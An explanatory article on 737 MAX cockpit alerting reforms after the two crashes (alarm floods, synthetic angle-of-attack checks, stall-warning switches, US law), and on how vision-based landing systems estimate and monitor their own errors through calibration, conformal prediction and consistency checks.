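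At these accuracies, most detections of missed alarms would be wrong unless pilots missed alarms often. Suppose pilots miss one alarm in ten and the software is right 76% of the time for both missed and heard alarms. Of every 100 alarms, it would correctly flag about eight as missed and wrongly flag about 22, so only about a quarter of its repeats would be necessary. An unnecessary repeat does less harm than a false alarm about a new danger, because the condition is real. But it would add a sound when the crew is busiest, and the software would still fail to flag about a quarter of missed alarms.

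## How can a flood of alerts be reduced without hiding the one that matters?

When several alerts compete for a crew's attention, making one louder may not help, but designers can rank the alerts, hold some back at busy moments, group several under one heading, reject the faulty data behind them, or let the crew switch one off. Each method keeps some information from the crew, at least for a while, and occasionally the crew will need it. Boeing and the regulators considered nearly all of these methods for the 737 MAX after its two crashes.

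### How many alerts are too many?

Oil refineries and chemical plants can have far larger floods of alarms than a cockpit, because adding an alarm to a computerised control room costs almost nothing. In the last 11 minutes before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms. The British industry guide EEMUA 191 and the American standard ISA-18.2 now put the most one operator can handle at about ten alarms in ten minutes.

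The limit gives the operator roughly a minute to notice each alarm, find its cause and respond. It is a rule of thumb, so people do not suddenly fail at the eleventh alarm. Plants often start by fixing the few alarms that sound most often, such as one that keeps switching on and off because the level in a tank hovers around the threshold. Having the alarm end at a slightly lower level than the one that starts it prevents this without hiding a real overflow. But a lower daily count doesn't guarantee a smaller flood in an emergency, when different alarms sound.

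Lion Air 610 hardly had a flood by this standard, because its crew had about half a dozen kinds of alert in 11 minutes. But the stick shaker ran for nearly the whole flight, and none of the other alerts led to a checklist for the trim. A limit on the number of alerts doesn't account for how much each one distracts the crew or whether it helps them identify the problem.

### Ranking and grouping

The 737 does not rank failures as ECAM does, so its crews must choose between checklists themselves. After the crashes, the British pilots' union BALPA and Ethiopian Airlines asked for a single checklist that combined Airspeed Unreliable with Runaway Stabilizer. The FAA refused in its November 2020 directive, which set the conditions for the MAX to fly again. It argued that a checklist has to suit every failure that might lead a crew to it, not only a faulty angle-of-attack sensor.

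The FAA also had several crews fly the failures where a combined checklist might have helped. It concluded that the order of the two checklists was no longer critical, mainly because Boeing had changed MCAS. The new software compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and shuts MCAS down for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It also limits how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so that pilots can always keep control with the column alone. Ranking problems matters most when one of them is urgent, and the redesign removed the urgent one.

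Many commenters also wanted a light or voice alert each time MCAS moved the trim. The FAA refused this too, arguing that a genuine activation happens close to a stall, when the crew already have the stick shaker, a heavier column and amber markings on the speed display, and that another alert could distract them from recovering. This is reasonable for a genuine activation, but during a false one the crew now depend on the software to detect the fault and shut MCAS down. The shutdown does light the master caution.

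Grouping goes further than ranking by replacing several messages with one that covers them all. This is difficult on the 737 because, as EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) explains, separate computers process the signals from the two sensors, and nothing connected the "disagree" messages to the sensor that caused them.

Grouping alerts can hide a second, unrelated failure that produces one of the same symptoms. Suppose a display listed "IAS DISAGREE" only as a consequence of a bad angle-of-attack sensor, and ice then blocked an airspeed probe. The crew would get no new message. Software can guard against this by checking how large each symptom is, not just whether it is present. On Lion Air 610, a sensor error of about 21 degrees made the two speed displays differ by about 15 knots. If they had differed by 80 knots, the sensor error could not have fully explained the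 difference, and software that groups alerts should then show the speed message separately.

### Holding alerts back by phase of flight

Inhibiting an alert during certain phases of flight assumes that the crew can briefly do without it. It also assumes that the computers have identified the phase correctly. The suspected relay fault at Madrid and the Qantas A380's frozen speed signal show that this is not certain.

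The FAA explains that the 737 MAX does not compare its angle-of-attack sensors before flight because wind can turn the vanes on a parked aircraft, so a comparison at the gate would produce many unwanted alerts. Commenters suggested comparing the sensors at 90 knots during the takeoff run, when the oncoming air should have lined up both vanes. The FAA declined because its rules did not require this kind of check.

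On Lion Air 610, the sensor was already giving wrong readings before takeoff, so a check at 90 knots would probably have exposed the fault while the aircraft was still on the runway. But designers hold alerts back at that point because stopping a fast takeoff has its own risks. An alert about a tripped air-conditioning unit can wait until the aircraft is safely airborne. The case for an exception is stronger when a faulty sensor will set off a false stall warning at liftoff, provided that the check rarely raises false alerts itself.

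### Stopping the false reading at its source

The alerts on Lion Air 610 came from one wrong number, so rejecting it would have prevented most of them. But with only two sensors, it is hard to know which reading to reject. Satcom Guru's *737 aoa and redundancy* (2019) explains that two sources can reveal a fault, and the system can then shut down the function that uses them. To keep the function running, the system needs a third source to show which of the two is wrong.

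It is acceptable for MCAS to shut down when the two sensors disagree, since EASA's flight tests found that the aircraft stays stable without it. Shutting down a stall warning is less acceptable, because one of the sensors is probably right and the aircraft may be close to a stall. EASA at first wanted a third physical sensor. Aviation Week's *Enhanced Angle-Of-Attack System Set For 737-10 Flight Tests* reports that EASA agreed to let the MAX return after Boeing committed to developing a "synthetic" sensor that would draw on other data.

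A synthetic value is an estimate of the angle of attack that does not use the vanes. In wings-level flight through calm air, the calculation is simple:

angle of attack ≈ angle of the nose above the horizon − angle of the flight path above the horizon

The aircraft's gyroscopes supply the first angle. The second comes from comparing the aircraft's climb rate with its speed. Suppose an airliner leaves the runway at 170 knots, which is about 17,200 feet per minute, and climbs at 2,700 feet per minute with its nose 15 degrees up. Its path slopes upwards at about 9 degrees, so the angle of attack is the difference, about 6 degrees. If the left vane reads 27 degrees and the right reads 6, the estimate shows that the left vane is faulty.

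The estimate is rough. In this example, air rising at 1,000 feet per minute would throw it off by about 3 degrees, which is too much for triggering a stall warning but small compared with an error of 21 degrees. The estimate must also avoid data that the suspect vane has already corrupted, as it did the captain's speed and altitude on Lion Air 610. *Synthetic air data system* describes several methods that combine data such as satellite-measured ground speed, the aircraft's attitude and the wind.

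The same calculation could have helped on Air France 447, where the computers rejected true readings instead of accepting false ones. At the end of that flight, the aircraft was descending about as fast as it was moving forward, so its path sloped about 45 degrees below the horizon while its nose pointed above the horizon. Ignoring wind, the angle of attack had to be more than 45 degrees. The calculation doesn't use readings from the vanes or the airspeed probes.

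Accounts differ on whether Boeing's system calculates such a value. *Cantwell pushes to clear Boeing’s final 737 Max models, with conditions* (Gates, 2022) describes a third measure that the flight computer calculates from other sensors. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) instead describes five "monitors" that each check whether a vane is behaving normally, and gives three of them as examples.

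| Situation | Expected behaviour of the vane | Fault the check could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Nose rises at takeoff | Turns briefly to a high angle | A vane that is stuck |
| Speed has built up after takeoff | Returns to near zero | A reading that is always too high |
| Bird or other object hits the vane | None; a broken vane may swing to a very high angle and lose its heating current | A broken vane |

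If a vane fails a check, the software blocks its data from reaching other systems or substitutes a default value. The pilots' main displays then show "AOA FAIL" and which vane failed, left or right. The crew therefore get one message about the cause instead of several about its effects.

The Lion Air sensor would probably have passed the first check, because it moved normally and only its starting point was wrong. It should have failed the second, though the stick shaker might still have run briefly after liftoff, until the aircraft was fast enough for that check to work. The third check fits the Ethiopian case better, since the FAA notes that the flight data showed a heater failure just as the reading jumped.

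Boeing tested the system in simulators and by inserting faults during real flights. Its engineers also searched several million flight records from the MAX and the previous 737 generation, and found that the monitors would have caught every angle-of-attack sensor failure in those records. This is good evidence that the system catches the kinds of fault that have already occurred. Boeing gives no figure for how often the monitors would reject a healthy vane, which was the more damaging error on Air France 447.

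That error is unlikely for the second check because lift at a given angle grows with the square of the speed. At twice its stalling speed, a wing close to its critical angle would produce about four times the aircraft's weight in lift. Everyone on board would feel it, and it is more than engineers normally design an airliner to withstand. A reading of a very high angle at high speed in smooth flight is therefore almost certainly false. But this assumes that the speed reading is right, and a blocked probe could make it wrong.

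Before Boeing adopted the idea, Turkey's regulator, Ethiopian Airlines and others had asked the FAA in 2020 to require software that combined heater failures, sudden jumps and a synthetic estimate to recognise a bad sensor. The FAA replied that its regulations did not require this and that crews could use the checklist for unreliable airspeed. But EASA found in simulator tests that the original version of that checklist gave crews an excessive workload.

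### Letting the crew silence a warning

Transport Canada's test pilots called the "constant noise and vibration" of a false stick shaker a "significant impediment" to flying the aircraft safely, according to FlightGlobal. When Canada and the European Union cleared the MAX in January 2021, they allowed crews to stop a false stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker. They also required coloured caps to make the right breakers easier to find. The Government of Canada (2021) said the change would reduce workload, given the lessons of the two accidents.

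The FAA declined to add this step to its own checklist. It argued that the breakers were hard for some pilots to reach, that the checklist was already long, and that pulling the wrong breaker could create another hazard. It accepted that a false stick shaker warning is distracting but found that it did not affect control of the aircraft. AVweb's *Stick Shaker Disagreement Threatens MAX Consensus* reports a broader worry at the FAA that letting pilots shut off a safety system would set a dangerous precedent.

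Boeing has since added a switch that pilots pull to stop the stick shaker. This resolves the FAA's practical objections, because the crew no longer have to search a panel of breakers. Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* describes switches that also silence false overspeed warnings. The stick shaker and an overspeed warning were both active near the end of Lion Air 610.

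The more serious objection is that a silenced warning may later be true. A crew might silence the stick shaker soon after takeoff, then slow down to land an hour later, when a real stall is more likely and the warning is off. But a stick shaker that is already running cannot warn of anything new. On the Lion Air flight of 28 October, the stick shaker on the captain's side ran for about 96 minutes, and it would have felt the same if the aircraft had approached a real stall. Silencing that side loses no information as long as the fault lasts, and the other side has its own independent stall warning, which can still work.

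This reply does not cover every fault. A frozen vane may thaw and start giving true readings, and ice could affect both vanes at once. The crew may also mistake a true warning for a false one. Air France 447's crew may have dismissed a true stall warning, and a switch would have let them turn it off.

An "AOA FAIL" message would give the crew independent evidence for the decision, but it may not appear when they need the switch. Boeing intends the switch as a backup for faults the monitors miss, and those faults would not trigger the message. The pilots would then have to compare their displays with the standby instrument, as the captain did on 28 October. A switch that worked one side at a time, and turned itself back on when the two sensors agreed again, would reduce the harm from a mistake.

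### What US law requires

U.S. law first required a modern alerting system on every new airliner type, and then required narrower changes to every 737 MAX. From 27 December 2022, section 116 of the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act (U.S. Congress, 2020) barred the FAA from approving new airliner types unless their alerting systems distinguished between warnings, cautions and advisories and helped the crew decide what to do first. Section 116 also ordered the FAA to carry out two of the NTSB's 2019 recommendations, but not the two that called for diagnostic tools.

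Congress had expected the FAA to approve the MAX 7 and MAX 10 within those two years, but the pandemic and stricter reviews delayed both. Without a change in the law, Boeing would have had to redesign the planes' alerting systems or abandon the planes. In July 2022, its chief executive hinted that the company might cancel the MAX 10.

Boeing argued that pilots would be safer with the same system on every MAX. AviationPros' *American Airlines Pilots Oppose Congressional Extension for Boeing, Demand Upgrade* reports that the Allied Pilots Association, the union at American Airlines, rejected the idea that a modern system would confuse its members and said it would help them identify failures and set priorities. Claims Journal's *Lawmakers Back Key Boeing 737 MAX Certification Deadline Waiver* (2022) reports that families of the crash victims also opposed an exemption, as did Chesley "Sully"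 Sullenberger, the pilot who landed an airliner on the Hudson River.

Other unions sided with Boeing. Gates reports that Southwest's pilots asked Congress for the exemption and that the larger Air Line Pilots Association expressed confidence in the MAX. IFPTE, a union of engineers and technical staff, said that Congress had inadvertently created the deadline for these two aircraft. Senator Maria Cantwell proposed the compromise, which became law on 29 December 2022 as section 44744 of Title 49 of the US Code.

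Section 44744 keeps the requirement for a modern alerting system but exempts type certificate applications submitted before 27 December 2020, including those for the MAX 7 and MAX 10. In return, every version of the MAX must have two "safety enhancements": a "synthetic enhanced angle-of-attack system" and a way for pilots to turn off stall and overspeed alerts. The FAA may accept equivalent changes, and Boeing has to pay for them.

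The deadlines depend on the FAA's approval of the MAX 10. The FAA first approved the MAX 7, for which it says it required changes to the flight-control software, crew alerting and engine anti-ice system (FAA, 2026). It approved the MAX 10 eleven weeks later (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*).

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 August 2026 | FAA approves the MAX 7 |
| 20 October 2026 | FAA approves the MAX 10, which starts both deadlines |
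| 20 October 2027 | The FAA may no longer issue a first airworthiness certificate to any MAX without the enhancements |
| 20 October 2029 | Nobody may operate a MAX without them |

The 2027 deadline applies to each new aircraft, not only to new models, because every aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate before it can enter service. For aircraft already flying, the FAA tells US airlines in *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* to expect instructions for installing new hardware, including a cockpit panel. In *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), the FAA commits to monitoring both Boeing and the airlines so that they finish in time. EASA had already agreed with Boeing in 2021 that aircraft in service would get the angle-of-attack changes.

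The compromise probably does more about the fault that caused both crashes than the original law would have done. The 2020 requirement did not apply to the MAX 8 and MAX 9, which the FAA had already approved, but the new one applies to every MAX. The compromise does less about unforeseen failures. EASA found several weaknesses in the 737's alerting system, although it saw no sign of an unsafe condition in the previous generation's long service record. If another component sets off a confusing combination of alerts, a MAX crew will still have no central system to help them choose what to do first.

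### Software that looks for the root failure

Boeing's monitors diagnose one kind of component using rules that engineers wrote in advance. A more general aid would work out which failure best explains all the active alerts, as the NTSB wanted diagnostic tools to do. It would need to store which alerts each failure produces and how often, and to consider which alerts are absent as well as which are active.

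Such a diagnosis can be wrong, and its reliability depends on how common each fault is. Suppose a faulty angle-of-attack sensor produces a stick shaker and a speed disagreement 90% of the time, while a blocked airspeed probe produces the same pair only 1% of the time. If the two faults are equally common, the sensor is 90 times as likely to be the cause. But if blocked probes are ten times as common, the sensor is only nine times as likely, and an aid that always blamed it would be wrong in one such case in ten. Engineers have little data on how often rare faults occur.

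A learned system could estimate these figures from records of past failures instead of having engineers supply them. This should work best for faults that recur often and worst for an event like Qantas 32, because no earlier flight had produced the same pattern of failures. A language model could also read the aircraft's manuals and suggest a cause in plain words, even for a combination of failures that no rule covers. The crew would need some way to check the suggestion, because a clear explanation can still be wrong.

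A wrong diagnosis can be worse than none because it directs the crew to the wrong action. In January 1989, the pilots of a British Midland 737 shut down their working engine after the other one had failed, and 47 people died when the aircraft crashed short of East Midlands Airport. The pilots made that mistake without a diagnostic aid, but an aid that named the wrong engine could lead a crew to do the same. If it also hid the other engine's alerts, the crew would lose the evidence that might make them reconsider.

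When a diagnostic aid is wrong, the harm depends on how much it hides and what the crew do next. If the aid moves the likely cause to the top of the list but leaves the other alerts available, the crew have a chance to notice a contradiction. Comparing two speed displays does little harm if the diagnosis is wrong, so even a tentative suggestion to do so can be useful. Shutting down an engine may be impossible to reverse in time, so it should require much stronger evidence. Tests should include cases in which the aid is wrong and the crew do not know this in advance, because an aid's average accuracy does not show whether pilots would catch its mistakes.

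## How can a learned system tell that its output may be wrong?

Engineers can write validity checks for many of the ways a pressure sensor fails. A learned system is harder to check, because its output can look just as plausible when it is wrong. Airbus, for example, is developing a camera system that estimates an aircraft's position relative to the runway during landing, to supplement satellite navigation and airport radio beams. Such a system can estimate its own error, compare each image with its training images, or test its output against other evidence, but each method misses some failures. Its error estimate is least reliable in unusual conditions, when the crew need it most.

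### Why a neural network always gives an answer

The camera system first locates the four corners of the runway in the picture using a neural network, which is a long series of sums and multiplications whose settings come from training on example images. A separate calculation then finds the camera position that would put the corners at those points in the picture.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that locates the four corners of a runway in an image. The network divides the image into a grid and scores every cell for each corner. It converts each corner's scores into weights that add up to 100%, and the weighted average of the cells' positions becomes the corner's location. Because any set of weights has an average, the network produces four corners for any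 image, even a photograph of a car park. If an image contained no clue and every cell scored the same, the network would put all four corners in the exact centre of the picture.

Many systems first run a runway detector, which can report that there is no runway. It gives each possible runway a confidence score and discards those with low scores. But Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, note that these scores often overstate or understate the real uncertainty. Detections scored 0.9, for example, may not be correct nine times in ten.

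There are three different reasons to doubt an output, and each needs its own method.

| Reason for doubt | Example | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence on a familiar kind of input | A distant runway fills only a few pixels | Predicted variance, ensembles |
| Input outside the training range | Fog, after training in clear weather | Out-of-distribution detectors, checks on operating conditions |
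| Disagreement with another source | The corners do not fit the runway's known shape | Consistency tests |

### Learning to predict the error

A network can output an uncertainty estimate with each corner, usually as a standard deviation, which is roughly the typical size of the error. (The variance is its square.) Nobody can label the training images with the right standard deviation, so the network has to learn it from its own errors. During training, developers adjust the network to reduce a penalty:

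penalty = (error ÷ standard deviation)² ÷ 2 + natural logarithm of the standard deviation

If a corner is 3 pixels off, a predicted standard deviation of 1 pixel gives a penalty of 4.5, and one of 10 pixels gives about 2.3. The lowest penalty, about 1.6, comes from predicting 3 pixels. Over many images, this pushes the predicted standard deviation towards the typical error for images of that kind.

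Calibration is the agreement between a system's uncertainty estimates and its actual errors. Suppose the system gives a range for each of 1,000 corners, each with a 90% probability of containing the true corner. The system is well calibrated if about 900 of the ranges contain the true corner, and overconfident if only 800 do.

Ranges that are right 90% of the time overall can be right much less often in some conditions. Suppose 900 of those corners come from clear images and 100 from hazy ones. If the ranges contain the true corner 855 times in clear images and 45 times in hazy ones, the total is 900 out of 1,000, which matches the stated 90%, but the rate in haze is only 45%.

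Ranges can be well calibrated but too wide to be useful. Valentin and colleagues compare them to forecasts that give the same chance of rain every day of the year, so they also measure sharpness, which is how narrow the ranges are.

The researchers used 10,093 training images and 1,261 test images from LARD, a public collection of runway views from the landing approach. Their most accurate network located runway corners with an average error of less than half a pixel. A smaller network, used to study uncertainty, had an average error of 0.8 pixels and typically predicted a standard deviation of about 1 pixel. It was slightly overconfident, so the researchers suggest widening its standard deviations by about 20% for safety-critical use.

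These results may be somewhat inflated, because Valentin and colleagues split the images at random. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) warn that images of the same runway are so alike that a random split leaks information from one set into the other.

At Airbus, Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026) had far more data for *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, with over a million real images from landings at several airports, by day and by night. They added a part that predicts uncertainty to an already trained network, which they left unchanged so that earlier tests of its accuracy would remain valid. The uncertainty estimates for the runway's corners were well calibrated, but those for the aircraft's position were less accurate, partly because a small error in locating a distant runway in the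 image can become a large error in position.

The team also tried the system on images from a foggy approach to Charlotte, North Carolina, which were unlike its training images. The network failed on several of them, and its predicted uncertainty did not consistently reveal the failures. The network had learned how large its errors were on familiar images, and what it learned did not carry over to the fog.

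An ensemble may do better in such cases. Developers train several networks separately for the same task and compare their outputs. Training tends to make the networks give the same answer on familiar images, but their answers can differ more on others. Five networks agree if they all place a corner between 99 and 101 pixels from the edge of the picture, but if their answers range from 80 to 120, the system should not rely on any of them.

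An ensemble works only if its networks make different mistakes. Zouzou and colleagues ran two detectors on the same runway images and found no clear relation between their accuracies, which is encouraging. But networks trained on the same images can still make the same mistakes. Ensembles also need more computing power. Valentin and colleagues' networks processed 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop, so running five in turn would cut that to between 6 and 12. None of these landing studies tested whether an ensemble would expose failures like those at Charlotte.

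### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a system's past errors to set a limit on its next one, with a mathematical guarantee on how often the error will exceed that limit. Developers could use it to set a limit that the camera system's position error will exceed on no more than 1% of approaches.

1. They record 999 approaches that played no part in training, using a more accurate instrument to measure the true position.
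2. They calculate the camera system's error at the same point on each approach, say one kilometre from the runway.
3. They sort the 999 errors from smallest to largest.
4. They take the 990th smallest error as the limit, because 99% of 999 + 1 is 990.
5. On later approaches, the system reports its position with that limit as the margin. If the 990th error was 12 metres, the margin is 12 metres.

The proof is a matter of counting. If the next approach is of the same kind as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in a ranking of all 1,000 errors. In 990 of those places, it is no larger than the limit. The general rule, which *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) applies to test flights, is:

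rank of the limit = (number of recorded errors + 1) × (1 − allowed miss rate), rounded up

The rule requires no assumption about the network or the pattern of its errors, so a poor network gets a wide margin. But stricter targets need more data. A 1% target needs at least 99 recorded approaches, and a target of one in 100,000 needs at least 99,999.

The 99% guarantee is an average over approaches like those recorded and does not give the probability for any particular approach, just as 90% calibration overall did not mean 90% in haze. Developers can make the margin wider when the network is less confident. They divide each recorded error by the network's predicted standard deviation before sorting, then multiply the resulting limit by the standard deviation it predicts for the new image. The guarantee is still an average.

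Zouzou and colleagues used conformal prediction to correct the box that a detector draws around the runway. Before the correction, the boxes overlapped the runway well but very rarely contained all of it. The team enlarged them, aiming to contain the whole runway at least 70% of the time. The enlarged boxes did so between 73.9% and 77.1% of the time, depending on the detector and method. They probably exceeded the target because the team had divided the allowed error equally among the four sides, which is a cautious method. A 70% target is far too low for landing an airliner, and a higher one would need larger boxes.

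The recorded errors must also be representative, so they should come from many approaches, not just many images of a few. *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling* (2026) reports error limits based on 481 measurements from seven runs. On one further flight, 716 of 790 errors, or 90.6%, fell within limits designed to contain 90% of them. The paper states that the condition for the guarantee was not met, because measurements from the same run are related and the later flight used a different controller. One flight also cannot show how often the limits would hold on other flights.

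The guarantee can fail badly when conditions change. In *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) studied cameras that estimate the position and orientation of a nearby spacecraft. They set the limits using computer-generated images, then tested them on real ones. In the worst case, for 43.5% of the test images, the range looked normal but did not contain the true answer.

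Such failures fell to at most 3.3% when software made the computer-generated images look like the real ones before the limits were set. This method restored the promised coverage only for targets that allowed a miss rate of 10% or more. It also required real images from the new conditions, so it would not help with a kind of fog that nobody had photographed.

### Recognising unfamiliar images

A network's own uncertainty estimate may not reveal an unfamiliar input, so engineers can add a runtime monitor that checks for one. Dario and colleagues compared three such monitors on finding the runway in an image.

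The operating-conditions monitor checks that the aircraft is where the designers meant the system to work, for example within three nautical miles of the runway and on a path sloping between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees. The out-of-distribution detector measures an image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges, and rejects the image if any of these is more extreme than in almost all the training images. The model-behaviour monitor checks values inside the network, just before its output, and rejects any outside the ranges recorded when the network was right.

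The team trained a small network on 6,410 computer-generated images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted an output as wrong if the network missed the runway, reported a false one, or drew a box that poorly matched the true one. By this strict standard, 20.2% of the outputs were wrong. The table converts the published results into shares of the wrong outputs and of the correct outputs.

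| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Share of rejections that were wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Out-of-distribution | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Model behaviour | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 24% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would have found wrong outputs for about 20% of them, so the first two monitors in the table predicted errors barely better than chance. All three together rejected 41% of the images, and 18% of the outputs they accepted were still wrong. Dario and colleagues emphasise that each monitor caught errors the others missed, but conclude that monitors like these reject too much for safety-critical use.

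Besides predicting errors, a monitor can check operating conditions to keep the system within the limits for which its designers have evidence. An output produced outside those limits may be correct, but nobody has shown that it can be trusted.

However, this monitor needs the aircraft's position from another source, such as satellite navigation. If the crew are relying on the camera because satellite signals have failed, the monitor may have failed too. It also could not check for fog in this experiment, because the LARD images have no weather records.

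The team then degraded the test images with glare, blur, fog and electronic noise, each at three strengths. Four of the 15 combinations show how differently the monitors behaved.

| Test images | Outputs that were wrong | Out-of-distribution detector: wrong / correct outputs rejected | Model-behaviour monitor: wrong / correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24% | 37% / 41% | 21% / 10% |
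| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

The out-of-distribution detector recognised heavy fog and noise almost every time, but it could not tell whether the network's outputs were still correct. Rejecting every output makes sense in heavy noise, when most are wrong. In heavy fog, 71% of the outputs were correct, and nearly all of those were discarded. Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the network's error rate but hardly changed the four image properties.

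The model-behaviour monitor did best on ordinary images, but it caught only 6% of wrong outputs in heavy noise, where the network failed most often. This is possibly because it checks only the runways that the network reports, so it has nothing to check when noise hides the runway and the network reports none. A monitor that relies on the network's internal numbers can fail when the network does.

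### Checking the output against other evidence

A satellite navigation receiver can detect faulty measurements without knowing its true position. It needs signals from four satellites to calculate its position and correct its clock. With a fifth, it can check whether all the measurements fit a single position. If they don't, at least one is faulty. Engineers call this check receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM).

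Valentin and colleagues adapted the test to runway corners. Four corners provide eight measurements, one horizontal and one vertical for each. The aircraft's position and attitude (which way it is pointing and tilting) have six unknowns, so two measurements are left over for checking. The system finds the position and attitude that fit best, calculates where the corners should then appear, and compares these places with the network's output:

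mismatch = sum of (gap ÷ predicted standard deviation)²

Even slight overconfidence can cause many more false alarms. If the network's uncertainty estimates are right, the mismatch will exceed 23 about once in 100,000 images. If the true standard deviations are 20% larger than predicted, about the overconfidence that Valentin and colleagues found, it will exceed 23 about once in 3,000 images.

In one failure, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position could make a runway of the known length look like that. When the researchers introduced the same error into all their test images, the resulting mismatches were clearly separate from normal ones. They did not give a detection rate, and this was the only artificial fault they tested.

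This method can catch the confident errors that predicted variance misses, because a small standard deviation makes each gap count for more. But it can catch them only if the corners' errors are inconsistent with one another. If the network located a parallel runway of the same size, all four corners would fit perfectly and the calculated position would still be wrong. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the test weakens as the corners' errors become more closely related, and that it cannot detect a fault if all the corners shift together.

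Another instrument could reveal the wrong runway if the system compares the two positions before combining them. Navigation computers usually combine sources by giving more weight to those with smaller standard deviations. If the camera's standard deviation is 2 metres and the satellite receiver's is 4, the camera gets 80% of the weight. If fog then puts the camera's estimate 40 metres off without changing its stated uncertainty, the combined position will be about 32 metres off. Klushyn and colleagues warn of this danger for their own uncertainty estimates. But the two sources should normally differ by only about 4.5 metres, so a 40-metre disagreement is easy to detect. As with the two angle-of-attack sensors on the 737 MAX, a third source may be needed to show which one is wrong.

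Even a working consistency test lets some errors through. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large these errors could be. The method finds the fault that would move the estimated position furthest while disturbing the fit least, then adds a margin for ordinary errors. The total, called the protection level, is a bound that the true error should exceed only with a chosen small probability. If the protection level is larger than the largest safe error, the aircraft has to navigate by other means.

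When the system uses only the runway's four corners, the protection level can be very large. In a simulated approach to a 3-kilometre runway, the bound on the error in distance along the runway was more than 700 metres when the aircraft was 2 kilometres away. It fell below 140 metres when another instrument supplied the aircraft's attitude. Using 30 points on the runway instead of four also helped, reducing the bound at 1 kilometre from over 400 metres to less than 26.

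When the system must work out both position and attitude, four corners also allow for only one faulty corner at a time. The other three provide six measurements, just enough for the six unknowns. The test can detect that a corner is wrong but can't identify which one, because any three corners will fit some position and attitude.

These bounds also depend on how often faults occur. Satellite operators have long records of faults, but no comparable records exist for neural networks. Bruvik and colleagues assumed that each corner would be faulty in one image in 10,000, independently of the others. Fog is likely to violate both parts of that assumption, since it makes errors more common and can affect all four corners at once.

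## When should a learned system's uncertainty become an alert?

A system that rejects a doubtful output does not always need to alert the crew. A landing camera that takes ten pictures a second can drop one and use the next before a pilot could read a message about it. If the doubt lasts, another instrument may be able to take over. The crew need an alert when they have to act or change their plan, and designers have to work out in advance which situations will require that.

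### Four possible responses

| Response | When it suits | Example on a camera-guided approach |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the output silently | The next output will arrive before the loss matters | A wisp of cloud hides the runway in one image |
| Switch to a fallback | A simpler, trusted function can do the same job | The aircraft follows the airport's radio beam instead |
| Inform the crew | They may need to change their plans, but not at once | The camera fails 20 minutes before landing |
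| Demand action | Only the crew can keep the aircraft safe, and time is short | The camera and its fallback both fail near the ground in fog |

A message that requires no action from the crew only takes attention from their other tasks. When action is required, the time available for it determines whether the alert should be an advisory, a caution or a warning.

Designers also have to consider whether the crew can judge the situation better than the fallback can. In clear weather, pilots can look out of the window to check whether the camera has found the right runway. In fog they can't, so if an alert required them to choose between two instruments, they would lack the evidence to do so.

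Regulators have already settled this question for midair collisions. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which instructs pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft comes too close. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, in which the pilots of one aircraft followed a controller's instruction that conflicted with TCAS. Standard procedures give TCAS priority over the controller.

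Switching to a fallback without alerting the crew is risky if the switch changes their job, as when the autothrottle at San Francisco left speed control to the pilots. The crew should also get an alert when the switch uses up the last backup, because they may want to land somewhere with better weather while they still can.

Some systems can withhold an action instead of alerting anyone. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021) proposes this for a drone that has to make an emergency landing. One program picks an area away from busy roads, and a separate monitor must confirm the choice before the drone flies there and opens a parachute. If the monitor rejects an area, the program could try another. But if the monitor rejected every area, the drone would be left in the air and would need a fallback.

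A system should record even the outputs it silently discards, because engineers cannot rely on pilots' reports. Pilots had reported few of the false height readings that preceded the Amsterdam crash.

### The model from satellite navigation

Satellite navigation already has a method for turning uncertainty into an alert. *Advanced RAIM*, a textbook chapter on checking satellite signals, gives the figures for LPV-200, an approach using satellite guidance down to about 200 feet above the runway.

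| Term | Meaning | Value for LPV-200 |
|---|---|---|
| Alert limit | The largest position error that is safe for the operation | 35 metres vertically, 40 horizontally |
| Protection level | A bound, calculated in flight, that the true error should almost never exceed | Varies during the flight |
| Time to alert | The longest allowed delay between an unsafe error and the alert | 6 seconds |
| Permitted risk | The chance of an unsafe error without an alert in time | 2 in 10 million per approach |

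The aircraft may use satellite guidance while the protection level is below the alert limit. Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011) explains that the decision depends on the protection level because nobody knows the true error during a flight. The protection level and the true error can differ, as in these examples with a vertical alert limit of 35 metres.

| Protection level | True error | Result |
|---|---|---|
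| 20 metres | 3 metres | The system is available and accurate |
| 20 metres | 25 metres | The bound is wrong, but the error is still safe |
| 20 metres | 40 metres | The error is unsafe and the crew get no alert |
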